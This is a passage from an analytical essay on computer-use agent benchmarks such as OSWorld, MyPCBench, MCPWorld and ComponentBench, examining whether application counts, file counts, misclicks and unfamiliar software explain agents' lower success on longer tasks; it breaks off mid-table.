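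*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also counts websites separately. It simulates one fictional person's computer, with ordinary desktop programs and 17 websites modelled on services such as Gmail, Uber and Chase Bank. Each site counts as an application, although all 17 run in Firefox. The 184 tasks each involve between 1 and 19 applications.

A rule for counting applications is hard to apply consistently to desktop programs. In one MyPCBench task, the agent has to make a spreadsheet of the tips Michael gives on food deliveries, and the label lists both the delivery site and LibreOffice Calc. In another, it has to make a Calc sheet with the cost of his taxi rides to the office, but the label lists only the taxi site. Of the first 100 tasks in the release, 36 have a single application on their label, and at least 4 of those also require a LibreOffice document. Labels sometimes list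 the file manager too, including for a task in which the agent only has to put a usual lunch order in the cart and stop before paying.

The terminal raises a similar question. One OSWorld task asks for a video's subtitles to be removed and saved as a separate file. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that placed the media player and a terminal side by side, then did the whole job by typing two commands in the terminal. Because the media player was also open, this could count as one application or two. A person who used only the media player's menus would have produced a different count.

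### Required and observed applications

Researchers can count the applications a task requires or the ones an agent opened, a distinction similar to that between required and realised length. *OSWorld 2.0* reports both. Based on the instructions and starting state alone, 70 of its 108 tasks (64.8%) need two or more applications. When the count includes applications that agents used in practice, the total rises to 82 (75.9%), so agents used a second application on 12 of the 38 tasks that seemed to need only one.

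The average of 2.44 includes this observed use, but the average of 1.35 for the original OSWorld may not. If it doesn't, the real difference between the benchmarks is smaller than the gap between the two averages.

Agents can also open fewer applications than a task requires. In MyPCBench, Jang and colleagues attribute 323 failed scoring items to agents that finished without opening an application they needed. One agent visited nine applications but never opened the restaurant site where it had to make a reservation. Counting opened applications would make that task look smaller because the agent failed it.

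Some agents use an application without opening it. In MyPCBench, the Claude models often read the user's data by sending commands to a website's server from the terminal. This use would appear in a count of data sources but not in a count of windows.

The required count is better for measuring required length because it doesn't depend on which agent attempted the task. But it still depends on how the annotator expected the task to be done. In another OSWorld task, the image editor GIMP was the required application only because the instruction said to use it to cut two seconds out of a video. The agent used a video tool in the terminal instead.

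### MyPCBench's results by number of applications

Each MyPCBench task has 3 to 13 scoring items, and a language model judges each item from the screenshots and the record of the agent's actions. A run is perfect if it passes every item. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect run on 66% of the tasks with one application and 36% of those with seven or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 46% to 14%. GPT-5.5 had a perfect run on 4.5% of the tasks with seven or more.

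The last group has only 22 tasks. Opus completed 8 of them, so its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 57%. The decline is still probably real, because if the number of applications made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 39 of 59 tasks and 8 of 22 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Opus's overall score implies a rate of about 53% on the 103 tasks in between.

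Partial scores show where the decline happens:

| Applications | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 87.4% | 69.9% | 67.3% | 44.8% |
| 2–3 | 72 | 82.4% | 66.8% | 63.1% | 49.0% |
| 4–6 | 31 | 79.8% | 61.8% | 32.6% | 33.0% |
| 7 or more | 22 | 67.9% | 54.1% | 19.5% | 28.3% |

The three closed models scored only 3 to 5 percentage points lower on tasks with two or three applications than on tasks with one, and Qwen scored 4 points higher. If each application added a similar amount of work, the tasks with two or three would be at least twice as long. Either doubling the length hardly affects these agents' scores or, more plausibly, the tasks with two or three applications aren't twice as long.

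Jang and colleagues conclude that the number of applications and the number of steps both strain an agent's ability to handle long tasks. They don't publish the average number of steps for each group, so their results can't show how closely the two rise together. The one ten-application run they describe in detail took 99 steps, which is long compared with Opus's average of 46.5 across the benchmark, but it is a single successful run chosen as an illustration.

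That run also came within one step of the limit. The benchmark allows 100 calls to the model, and the Claude agents take one action per call. An earlier draft, *MyPCBench* (2026), reports that Opus gained 7 percentage points, or about 13 tasks, between its 60th and 100th step. Opus was therefore still finishing tasks near the limit, and it may have failed some tasks with many applications because it ran out of steps.

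The number of scoring items per task rises only slightly with the number of applications. In the first 100 tasks of the release, the average is 5.9 items for one application, 6.7 for two or three, and 7.0 for four to six. None of those tasks has seven or more applications, but the average for the whole benchmark is 6.5 items, so the 22 largest tasks would average about 6.6 if the remaining smaller tasks follow the same pattern. If Opus had an independent 93% chance of passing each item, it would complete 66% of tasks with 5.9 items and 61% of tasks with 7. Having more items to pass can therefore explain only a small part of the fall to 36%.

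The kind of work changes much more. Of the 36 single-application tasks among those 100, 23 require what Jang and colleagues call a bounded action, such as booking a room or posting a message. None of the 20 tasks with four to six applications does. In 13 of those 20, the agent must check a claim or a plan against records from several places, for example whether the salary Michael claims in his messages matches his tax form and pay deposits. Across the whole benchmark, Opus averaged a partial score of 85.3% on bounded actions and 76.1% on this kind of checking. Some of the decline across the groups may therefore come from harder reasoning. A task within one application could also require hard reasoning, but the benchmark has fewer of those.

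The labels and the grading have both changed. In the earlier draft, Sonnet has the same overall results as in the later paper, but its rate on single-application tasks is 50% instead of 46%. The share of tasks that involve four or more applications is 35% in the draft, compared with the 29% implied by the later table. The researchers probably relabelled some of the tasks between the two versions. If so, about 11 tasks went from four or more applications to fewer than four, although the work they required stayed the same.

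The scores changed again after the paper appeared. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from July, lists Opus 4.6 at 58.2%, up from 55.4% in the paper, and Sonnet 4.6 at 50.5%, up from 39.1%. The average step counts are identical to the paper's, which suggests that the researchers regraded the same runs. Opus gained a net five tasks. If all five involved seven or more applications, its success rate on such tasks would be 59%, and most of the decline would disappear. There is no reason to expect that, but it shows how much the result depends on a few verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 led in July at 62.0%, with a limit of 200 steps.

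### One application or several in OSWorld

In the original OSWorld, using several applications seems to have roughly halved one agent's success rate but made almost no difference to people. The GPT-4V agent that worked from screenshots with numbered boxes completed 13.74% of the tasks with one application and 6.57% of those with several. The students whom Xie and colleagues tested completed 73.27% of the tasks with several applications, and their overall score implies that they completed 72.0% of the rest.

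Equal success doesn't mean the two groups of tasks took people equally long, because a person can spend more time on a longer task and still get it right. The students' success rates also hardly varied between kinds of software.

The agent's results also depend on which tasks and which setup go into the comparison. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4V with three kinds of input. Its success on all single-application tasks follows from the overall and multi-application figures:

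| Solver | All single-application tasks | Office programs only | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, plain screenshot | 5.0% | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4V, screenshot and text listing of the screen | 15.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4V, screenshot with numbered boxes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Students | 72.0% | 71.8% | 73.3% |

With a plain screenshot, GPT-4V did slightly better on the tasks with several applications. The text listing tripled its success on single-application tasks but didn't help on the others. The number of applications was the same in every row, so the size of its apparent effect depended on how the agent saw the screen. All the rates are low, and 6% of 101 tasks is about 6 tasks, so small differences in the last column could be due to chance.

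The choice of software matters as much as the number of programs. With numbered boxes, the agent completed 22.8% of the tasks in the browser, media player and mail program, but only 8.6% of those in the office programs, which is close to the 6.6% for tasks with several applications. If many of the tasks with several applications also involve spreadsheets or documents, as the exam-grading task does, then much of their difficulty may come from the office programs. A fairer test would compare a task that uses a spreadsheet and a browser with separate tasks in each of those two programs.

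### Where OSWorld's tasks came from

The two groups of tasks also differ in origin. For single-application tasks, Xie and colleagues drew on forums, tutorials, how-to sites and official guides, and used views and votes to judge which examples were popular and helpful. They found too few online examples of tasks that span several applications, so they brainstormed these by combining existing examples or taking ideas from daily life. The sources partly overlap, because they also list forums and how-to sites for the multi-application tasks.

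A popular forum question often concerns one obstacle. In one OSWorld task, the user has closed the slide panel in a presentation program and wants it back. The solution may be a single menu command, and the answer is already on the internet, so a language model may have seen it in training. A workflow that the researchers invented is less likely to have a published answer. Combining two existing examples also gives the model more to do. Comparing single-application tasks with multi-application tasks therefore partly compares common questions with new combinations of them.

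The two groups differ in other ways that Xie and colleagues' figures make it possible to calculate:

| | One application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 268 | 101 |
| Taken from other benchmarks | 82 | 2 |
| Deliberately impossible | 29 | 1 |
| Average length of instruction | 27 tokens | 51 tokens |
| Researchers' time to build each task | 2.4 hours | 7.4 hours |

Leaving out the thirty impossible tasks would lower the single-application rate of GPT-4V with numbered boxes only to about 13%. An agent can pass these tasks by giving up, which could have favoured the first group, but GPT-4V with numbered boxes passed about five of them.

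The longer instructions suggest that tasks with several applications state more requirements, which fits Epoch AI's finding that these tasks tend to need more actions. The 15-step limit would also have left the 2024 agents fewer spare steps on these tasks. So the number of applications probably rises with length in OSWorld, but it also rises with too many other things for the gap between 13.74% and 6.57% to measure the effect of either one.

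Researchers could now make a better comparison by matching tasks on action count and the programs they use, to see whether an agent still does worse when the work spans several applications. Task-by-task results for 67 agents on the benchmark by Xie and colleagues are public, and OSWorld-Human gives an action count for every task. The matched groups would be small, because there are 101 tasks that span several applications and many of them are unlike any single-application task.

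### What another application adds

Counting applications can put tasks in the wrong order of length, as two MyPCBench tasks show. In the first, Michael wants to know whether his employer's details agree across his taxi account, his professional profile and his tax form. The agent has to look up a short piece of text in each of the three and compare them. In the second, he wants five events on his calendar over the next two weeks, in different colours and with the same five colleagues invited to each. The second task requires 25 invitations and has ten scoring items to the first task's five, but the first counts as three times as large because it involves three applications instead of one.

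An extra application can add actions, a transfer of information and another interface to know, and the amounts vary separately.

Moving between applications takes few actions, since switching between open windows takes one key combination and opening a program takes a click or two. MyPCBench keeps the number of actions low by logging the user in to every site and bookmarking them all. On a real computer, a forgotten password or a security code could make the same switch much longer.

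Transferring information between applications can take very little work or a great deal. One MyPCBench task asks the agent to check in the chat program that a colleague, Pam, is among the user's contacts, and then to send her 100 dollars from the bank. The agent only has to carry over the confirmation that Pam is a contact. In another task, Michael asks whether he can afford two holidays he has booked, given his credit-card balance. The agent has to find the hotel prices on one site, the flight prices on another and the card balance on a third, decide which charges have already gone through, and add up the rest. Both tasks involve several applications, but only the second requires the agent to keep track of several figures at once.

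The transfer also becomes harder as more steps separate reading information from using it. In MyPCBench, the agents keep a full text record of their actions but only the 20 most recent screenshots. If an agent reads a price and doesn't write it down, it will have to go back for it once the screenshot showing it is gone. An application whose result the agent uses much later therefore adds more work than one whose result it uses immediately.

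Transfers also happen within a single application. An agent may have to copy a figure from one sheet of a workbook to another, or from the top of a long document to the bottom. This takes much the same work as copying the figure into a second program, but the number of applications stays at one.

Some interfaces take more learning than others. A second website with a search box and a list of orders works much like the first. OSWorld 2.0 also includes music-notation, audio-editing and scientific-plotting software, where even basic operations may be unfamiliar. Many of its single-application tasks deliberately use such programs. *OSWorld 2.0* says that its single-application tasks require either deep use of a specialised tool or focused work on one web service, so a low application count doesn't mean that a task is easy or short. An agent that reads a site's data from the terminal avoids the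 visual interface but has to know how to request the data.

### What counts as a file

Neither Xie and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues break their results down by the number of files in a task. MyPCBench's labels count the file manager as one application, however many files the agent opens in it. A researcher who wanted a breakdown by files would have to make several decisions about what to count.

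Suppose an agent receives a text file with the names of 1,500 annual reports, and must download them all and collect details of each company's technical staff in one spreadsheet. The task has one input file, 1,500 files to read and one file to hand in. All three counts are correct. If the list shrinks to 300 reports, the agent has a fifth as much to read but still hands in one file.

Some programs also split one document into many files. Older versions of the audio editor Audacity store a recording as a small project file and a folder of dozens or hundreds of sound fragments. An agent that edits the recording through Audacity works with one document, so the recording should count as one, but a script that counts the files in the folder would give a much larger number.

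Email makes the problem worse, because the number of files an agent opens can depend on how it does the task. MyPCBench gives Michael 2,398 emails, each stored as a separate file in a folder on his computer. The mail site reads from that folder. One task is to find who sends him the most mail. An agent that searches the folder with a script may read a file for every message in the inbox, but it will probably finish sooner than an agent that works in the mail site and opens no files.

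### Reading, searching, changing and comparing files

How much work each file adds depends on how the agent handles the files. Renaming 100 photographs by hand takes 100 separate renames, but it may take only one command if the new names follow a pattern. The command only helps an agent that thinks of it, and in 2024 Xie and colleagues found that agents were as prone as people to inefficiency in copying, pasting and batch editing.

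The number of actions needed to find a file also grows slowly with the number of files. If Michael asks where he saved the first chapter of his book, a search by name takes one action whether the computer holds 50 files or 5,000. More files make the search harder only if several have similar names or contents, so that the agent has to open them and decide which one he means.

Reading is different, because the agent usually has to take in each file's contents. A script can pull a total from 100 invoices with the same layout, but it will fail on scanned pages or on invoices that put the total in different places. In those cases, the number of files is a fair measure of repeated work, the kind that OS-Marathon adds on purpose by giving agents more items to process. It is still a poor guide to how long each file is, since two annual reports can contain more text than 200 receipts.

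Cross-referencing can grow fastest of all. Checking every student's exam against one answer key takes one comparison per exam. Checking a set of documents for any conflict between them may require comparing every pair, which for n documents means n(n − 1)/2 comparisons:

| What the agent has to do | 10 files | 100 files |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the files with one command | 1 command | 1 command |
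| Rename them by hand | 10 renames | 100 renames |
| Compare each file with one key | 10 comparisons | 100 comparisons |
| Compare every file with every other | 45 comparisons | 4,950 comparisons |

A good solver can often avoid most of the pairwise comparisons by reading each file once, recording its important facts in a table, and checking the table for conflicts. The number of pairs is therefore an upper limit on how much the work could grow.

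A task with few files can still require a lot of judgement. In one MyPCBench task, the agent has to check the lines of an unfinished tax return against two text files of income records. If a figure differs, the agent has to work out whether one source is out of date, the sources cover different things, or someone made a mistake. Jang and colleagues planted contradictions in Michael's records to test whether agents read all the sources. An agent that reads only one of two conflicting files may finish quickly with a confident wrong answer.

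Sometimes an agent can't resolve a conflict between files by reading another file or running a script. In OSWorld 2.0's expense-claim task, it has to notice an inconsistency in the supporting documents and ask a simulated user about it. Two such documents add little to a count of files, but handling them can be harder for an agent than renaming a hundred files.

A useful file count would therefore list files by operation, for example 12 to read, 3 to change and 2 to reconcile. It would also exclude files that the agent only has to search through, or report them separately. Even then, it would not measure dependency depth, which concerns whether the agent could handle the files in any order or needed the result from one to interpret the next.

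## How much of the decline comes from hard-to-find controls and unfamiliar software?

Awkward controls and unfamiliar programs can make an agent fail a task that needs only a few actions. Researchers have shown this by keeping the task the same and rearranging the screen, or by giving the agent a manual. Few studies report results by both task length and interface, so it is harder to tell how much of the decline on longer tasks comes from these problems.

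### How misclicks add up

Grounding errors lower the success rate more on long tasks, even when every control is equally easy to hit, because longer tasks give the agent more chances to misclick. Suppose 2% of an agent's clicks miss and each miss ruins the task. The agent then finishes 89% of 6-click tasks and 45% of 40-click tasks. If better grounding reduces the misses to 0.5%, the agent finishes 97% and 82%, and the decline shrinks from 44 percentage points to 15.

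Grounding errors, in which an agent fails to find or hit the right control, are a confound only if the controls in longer tasks are harder to find or hit. Comparing an agent's results with and without these errors can't show whether they are, because removing the errors makes success decline less with task length either way. Researchers would also have to compare the controls in short and long tasks.

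### The same task on a different screen

Xie and colleagues took 28 OSWorld tasks on which their GPT-4V agent did fairly well, succeeding 50.79% of the time. They moved the application's window, shrank it to its smallest size, or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. Success fell by 60 to 80%, which must be a relative fall because the agent started at about 51%. Its success rate was therefore roughly 10 to 20% after the changes.

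Putting a window back takes one or two actions, too few to explain the whole drop. If the original 51% success rate came from tasks that took six actions, each equally likely to fail, two more actions would lower it to about 40%. Choosing tasks on which the agent had done well may account for a little more of the drop, because some of those successes were probably lucky.

Poor aim can't explain much of the drop either, because this version of the agent used numbered boxes and didn't have to work out coordinates. It could switch between windows to some extent, but it failed to maximise the one it needed. It mainly struggled to get the right controls back into view.

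Misplaced clicks mattered more in the wider sample of failures from 2024. Over 75% of those failures included a misplaced click, whether or not it caused the failure. If an agent misses with 9% of its clicks, about 76% of its 15-click runs will contain at least one miss. But many of the misses did cause problems, because agents used up their steps clicking the same wrong place, or opened pop-ups and other programs and couldn't get back to the task.

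More recent experiments have also changed the interface while keeping the task the same. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agents on 15 simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in several versions of the same apps. Some versions had a dark theme or an ornate font, while others had misleading descriptions or German text. The average success rate of Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, ranged from 63% in one version to 4% in another. This gap isn't all due to grounding, because the changes to the text also test reading and language.

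*RealGUINoise* (2026) compares clean screens with noisy ones and finds that noise lowers completion for every agent. Noise also changes the path an agent takes and can cause detours and repeated attempts, which make the run longer.

### Testing one control at a time

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on individual web controls. Its 2,910 tasks cover 97 kinds of control, such as date pickers, sliders and tables with filters. People need a median of two steps per task, so length can hardly be the reason when agents fail.

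The agents attempted the same tasks through three interfaces. In two of them, they saw a screenshot along with either the accessibility tree or numbered boxes, and named the element they wanted. In the third, they saw only the screenshot and had to give coordinates.

| Model | Accessibility tree | Numbered boxes | Screenshot and coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
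| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 mini scored 34 percentage points lower when it had to work out where to click on its own than when it had the accessibility tree, while GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher without the tree. An estimate of how much grounding matters for one of these models would therefore be wrong for the other.

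Crowded pages mainly hurt agents when they clicked by coordinates. A moderate amount of clutter lowered average success by 14.3 points with coordinates but by only 0.2 points with the accessibility tree. Even GPT-5.4 fell from 86.1% to 72.6% with coordinates, well below its result with the tree. If long tasks involve more cluttered screens, an agent that clicks by coordinates will do worse on them even if length itself has no effect.

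Some controls are hard for agents even when operating them takes few steps. Guan and colleagues found nine kinds that people operate in one or two steps but agents operate correctly less than 60% of the time. Agents resized table columns correctly in 24% of attempts and set sliders with two handles correctly in 40%. They usually found the right slider but kept overshooting or undershooting the value. One such slider could make a short task harder than a much longer task that uses only ordinary buttons.

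In a second, harder set of 912 tasks, length and awkward controls increase together. People need an average of 5.2 steps for these tasks, up from 2.7 for the first set. When using coordinates, Gemini 3 Flash completed 85.4% of the first set but 60.9% of the second. If the extra steps had been no harder than the others, compounding would have lowered its success rate to about 74%, so the extra length explains a little under half of the fall. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 mini predicts a fall from 77.1% to about 61%, but its success rate fell to 37.7%.

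This estimate is rough because it uses average step counts. Guan and colleagues also filled the second set with difficult controls on purpose. The result shows that difficult controls can account for half of an apparent length effect, but not how much they account for in OSWorld, where nobody selected the long tasks for their difficult controls.

### MCPWorld: screen actions and tool calls

Another approach is to let the agent bypass the screen. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 201 tasks for ten open-source desktop programs that support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer functions that an agent can call directly. For example, an agent might call a function that creates a flashcard instead of opening a form and filling it in.

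Yan and colleagues ran the same agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the screen tools, with the MCP tools, and with both. They recorded people doing each task on the screen and sorted the tasks by the number of steps this took. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of completed tasks:

| Human screen steps | Tasks | Screen tools | MCP tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 73 | 66 (90.4%) | 46 (63.0%) | 66 (90.4%) |
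| 5–10 | 83 | 60 (72.3%) | 43 (51.8%) | 62 (74.7%) |
| 10 or more | 45 | 16 (35.6%) | 18 (40.0%) | 23 (51.1%) |

Yan and colleagues report that success fell by 54.85 percentage points with the screen tools and by 23.01 points with the MCP tools. In relative terms, success fell by 61% and 37%.

The paper concludes that MCP tools make an agent more robust on complex tasks because it relies less on error-prone screen actions. But the agent that had only MCP tools completed only two more of the longest tasks than the agent with screen tools. Its decline looks smaller mostly because it failed 27 of the shortest tasks, compared with 7 for the agent with screen tools.

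Nearly half of this agent's failures came from missing functions. If a program has no function for a task, the agent can't complete it, however short the task is. If missing functions ruled out the same share of tasks at every length, they would reduce the fall in percentage points but leave the relative fall unchanged. The relative falls of 61% and 37% are therefore the fairer comparison, and they still differ considerably.

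Grounding probably explains little of that gap. Of the 59 failures with screen tools, Yan and colleagues attributed 3 to imprecise clicks, 1 to an element the agent couldn't find, and 43 to limited reasoning. Even if all four grounding failures were on the longest tasks, fixing them would raise success on those tasks only from 36% to 44%.

The time limit could explain much more, possibly all of the difference between screen tools and MCP tools. Each attempt had to end within 300 seconds, and 11 of the failures with screen tools were timeouts, compared with none of the failures with MCP tools. If all 11 were long tasks that the agent would otherwise have finished, its success rate on the longest tasks with screen tools would have been 60%, and its relative fall would have been 34%, slightly less than the fall with MCP tools. That assumption is extreme, and repeated misclicks may have caused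 some of the timeouts.

The agent could also run terminal commands in the setting with screen tools, so it could avoid some of the clicking.

### What a count of screen actions leaves out

MCP tools remove the need to aim, but they also shorten tasks. Suppose every click and every function call succeeds 95% of the time, and one call does the work of four clicks. When a task grows from 4 clicks to 12, the success rate falls from 81% to 54% for an agent that clicks, and from 95% to 86% for an agent that calls functions. The second agent's success rate falls less because it takes fewer actions, even though each action is equally reliable.

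As with scripts, a human count of screen actions can greatly overstate a task's length for an agent that calls functions or types commands. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that on 45 phone tasks chosen to favour the command line, agents using commands averaged 10.7 steps, about half as many as agents using the screen.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, made a stricter comparison. They tested agents on 440 desktop tasks, allowing either screen actions alone or a fixed set of commands for each program. Each task had the same goal, starting state and checks for both kinds of agent. The best screen agent, based on GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command agent passed 48.2%. After the researchers repaired gaps in the commands, the command agent passed 69.3%. They used the scoring checks to find those gaps, so the 69.3% figure is an upper limit on what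 better commands could achieve.

Which interface did better thus depended on how complete the commands were. On a different set of 343 tasks, *OpenComputer* (2026) also found that screen agents passed more tasks than a command-line agent, although the command-line agent was much faster. An agent without access to the screen avoids grounding errors but can fail in other ways, so its results are a poor estimate of how well a screen agent would do if it made no grounding errors.

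Zhou and colleagues also read 80 failures by the best screen agent. They attributed 39% to not finding the right control and 61% to errors in the sequence of operations, such as doing steps in the wrong order or missing a confirmation. Both kinds of failure can come from not knowing the program. An agent that can't find a setting may have overlooked a visible button, or it may not know which menu to open.

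### Is grounding still the main problem?

Grounding, which means finding the coordinates of a control on the screen, clearly held agents back until 2025. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) kept GPT-4o as the planner and gave it a new grounding model. This agent outperformed earlier ones that used much larger grounding models. Better grounding was enough to raise success without any improvement in planning.

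There are two main reasons to doubt that grounding explains most of the decline today. First, METR points out that misplaced clicks might not explain the short time horizons on WebArena, where agents could read the structure of the page.

This is weak evidence about length, because METR estimated those horizons without task-by-task results. Some controls also remain hard when agents can read a page's structure. In ComponentBench, agents with the accessibility tree passed only 54% of tasks that required setting a precise value, for example on a slider.

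The second reason is that newer agents fail in other ways. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes from recorded runs that agents mostly carry out individual actions well, but lose track of requirements, overlook new information and submit work without checking it. Its results on tasks that need visual or spatial precision support this. GPT-5.5's average partial score on these tasks was 51.2% and Claude Opus 4.7's was 43.9%, compared with about 49% for both on the whole benchmark. The need for precision may lower Opus's score by a few points, but these tasks aren't much harder for either model than the rest.

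GPT-5.5 also spent 78% of its effort working without the screen, through code, direct requests to websites and changes to files. Yet it completed only 1 of the 38 longest tasks, so misclicks are unlikely to be the main reason it did so badly on them. Opus divided its effort evenly between the screen and these other methods, so grounding errors could explain more of its failures.

These conclusions come from reading logs, and nobody reran the tasks with easier controls. If an agent ticks the wrong box and doesn't notice, a reader may blame the failure on poor checking rather than the misclick. The labels also depend on the method. In ComponentBench, a set of rules classified 11% of failed runs as choosing the wrong element, while a language model that read one agent's failures classified 32% that way. The two methods covered different agents and used different categories, but both shares were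 well below the 75% from 2024.

### Success by program

If unfamiliar software causes the decline, agents should do worst in the programs they know least. Researchers can easily break results down by program, but the comparison is hard to interpret because programs also differ in how much work their tasks require.

GIMP is an example. The 2024 agent that tried its menus at random to reduce an image's brightness didn't know the program, but GIMP tasks are no longer especially hard for agents. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, list these results on OSWorld:

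| Agent | GIMP | Spreadsheets (Calc) |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA, 8 billion parameters | 80.0% | 32.8% |
| OpenCUA, 72 billion parameters | 76.9% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.7% | 66.0% |

The two open models did far better in GIMP than in Calc. GIMP tasks take far fewer actions, so length could explain the difference. Training could also explain it, since developers have had years to prepare their models for OSWorld's programs. Claude did worse in GIMP, but the gap amounts to only about two of the 26 GIMP tasks.

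In OSWorld 2.0, agents also had trouble with specialised documents. In one task, they had to build a 3D model of a support bracket in the design program FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. They read the dimensions and produced a plausible bracket, but the geometry was wrong. In a video-editing task, they worked out the edit from still frames and lost the timing of the transitions. Both tasks required agents to understand how the parts of a drawing or a timeline fit together, so knowing where the menus are would not have been enough.

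However, specialised work doesn't seem to dominate the benchmark's results. On the 30 tasks that involve editing images, sound, video or 3D models, GPT-5.5 averaged a partial score of 47.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 44.0%, both only slightly below their overall averages.

### Letting agents learn the software first

A better test varies how well the agent knows the software and keeps the tasks the same. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included two programs that agents had probably seen little or nothing of in training. Tableau makes charts from data, and MiniWord is a text editor that the researchers built with an unusual layout and unfamiliar icons.

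Five existing agents, one of them based on GPT-5, completed between 0% and 6% of the tasks in these programs, even though the tasks are short in both steps and time. Few of the benchmark's tasks take an expert ten steps or more, and the longest takes 14. People who had practised the Tableau tasks finished them in 16 seconds on average.

Liu and colleagues then had an agent explore each program before the test. It tried the menus and buttons one by one, checked what each did, and saved the procedures that worked. The small model Qwen-3-VL-8B had completed none of the tasks in either program. An agent using the same model and the saved procedures completed 25% of the Tableau tasks and 37% of the MiniWord tasks.

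That is strong evidence that not knowing a program can cause failure on short tasks. But the same exploration helped just as much on longer tasks in programs agents had seen before, raising success from zero to 33% in GIMP and 29% in LibreOffice. Perhaps the model knew these programs less well than one would expect from their popularity. Or the saved procedures may have helped because an agent that retrieves a complete procedure has fewer decisions to make. The agent also had a separate planning model and ready-made methods for precise actions, so knowledge of the software wasn't the only thing that changed.

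Yoon and colleagues used manuals instead. Before each task, a planning model read the relevant pages and wrote out the steps, including button names and keyboard shortcuts. The agents also practised on other tasks generated from the manual. The researchers tested the agents on five OSWorld programs and on the workplace chat program Slack, which several widely used benchmarks leave out.

| Agent | OSWorld programs: before | OSWorld programs: after | Slack: before | Slack: after |
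|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 36.8% | 47.3% | 26.7% | 49.3% |
| EvoCUA | 47.5% | 53.7% | 32.7% | 51.3% |

The gains on Slack were two to three times as large, as one would expect if the agents knew Slack less well. The comparison is rough because there were only 30 Slack tasks, and a language model judged them from the last screenshots, while scripts scored the OSWorld tasks.

Some of the gain also came from having a plan at all. The planning model has 27 billion parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for the agents it helped. In one spreadsheet task, UI-TARS-1.5 repeated the same three clicks 16 times and failed at the 50-step limit. With a plan written without the manual, it finished in seven steps. With the manual, it learned a shortcut for the formatting window and finished in five.

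Results from Liu and colleagues and from Yoon and colleagues show that unfamiliar software lowers success. Neither group compared short and long tasks in the same program at each level of familiarity, so their results don't show whether the effect is larger on long tasks or whether long tasks use unfamiliar software more often.

### Why human time can't adjust for familiarity

People slow down in programs they don't know, so human completion time partly reflects how familiar the software is to people. It doesn't account for software that is unfamiliar only to agents. For example, a student may use a chat program every day and never have opened a terminal, while an agent may have read thousands of pages about terminal commands and seen hardly any screenshots of that chat program.

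People get faster with practice during a timing session, but an agent that starts each run from scratch has to search for the controls again, unless someone has saved what it learned, as Liu and colleagues did.

Matching tasks on human time can even make the problem worse, because which of two matched tasks is harder can depend on the agent's training. Suppose one task takes a student three minutes because it requires 40 routine spreadsheet entries, and another takes three minutes because the student has to search for one command in GIMP. An agent that knows GIMP well will find the GIMP task much easier, since it needs only a few actions. An agent that has never seen GIMP may fail that task but complete the spreadsheet one.

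Timing experts instead excludes the time a student spends learning the software, but it still doesn't account for what the agent has to learn. The Tableau tasks that experts finished in 16 seconds would count as short on any scale of human time. In an evaluation with many such tasks, the agent would do poorly on short tasks, and its results might not decline with length at all. If the unfamiliar programs appeared mainly in the long tasks, the same agent would seem to have a serious problem with length.

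## What happens when tasks are lengthened on purpose?

The short and long tasks in an existing benchmark differ in software, controls and difficulty as well as length. Researchers can avoid some of these differences by making long tasks out of short ones. They have done so by repeating the same work on more items, joining separate tasks, and inserting extra steps into one task.

OSWorld's exam-grading task could grow in any of these ways. The user could add more students' papers, ask the agent to install a code-editor extension afterwards, or tell it to check before each entry whether the student has left the course. Each method holds something different fixed:

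| Method | What stays the same | What changes along with the amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating work on more items | The software and the procedure | The contents of the items, and how much the agent has to keep track of |
| Joining separate tasks | The parts and their checks | The length of the instructions, and the state in which each part starts |
| Inserting steps | The software and the original task | The kind of step, and often the number of decisions |

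### Repeating the same work

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Barretto and colleagues, 2026) presents 242 tasks in which an agent handles a series of documents or entries in the same way. In 160 tasks, it enters receipts into an expense report, on a website or in a spreadsheet. In the other 82, it copies courses and grades from a university transcript into an online calculator that works out the student's average.

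The expense tasks have four levels. Levels 1 and 2 each have five receipts and differ only in whether some are multi-page PDFs. Level 3 has about 15 receipts and level 4 about 30. The transcript tasks have three levels, in which the number of courses rises from tens to hundreds. The layout also gets harder, from one column to two and then to several pages, so these levels differ in more than the number of items.

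Wu and colleagues ran three agents once each on 24 tasks from levels 1 and 2. They kept the higher levels for future agents because these three did so badly on the lower ones. No agent completed any of the 16 expense tasks, even with 200 steps. Success was already zero at 5 receipts, so the results can't show how it changes between 5 and 30. A revised version of the benchmark reports that the best agent completed 11.53% of tasks and people completed 82.62%, but these overall rates don't show the effect of adding items either.

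The share of items that agents entered correctly tells more. The strongest agent was Agent S2.5, running on GPT-5. Wu and colleagues also ran it with a short demonstration, in which a person had worked through a few sample items. These are the results on the transcript tasks, after 100 steps on level 1 and 200 on level 2:

| | Level 1: courses attempted | Level 1: courses correct | Level 2: courses attempted | Level 2: courses correct |
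|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100% | 100% | 86% | 86% |
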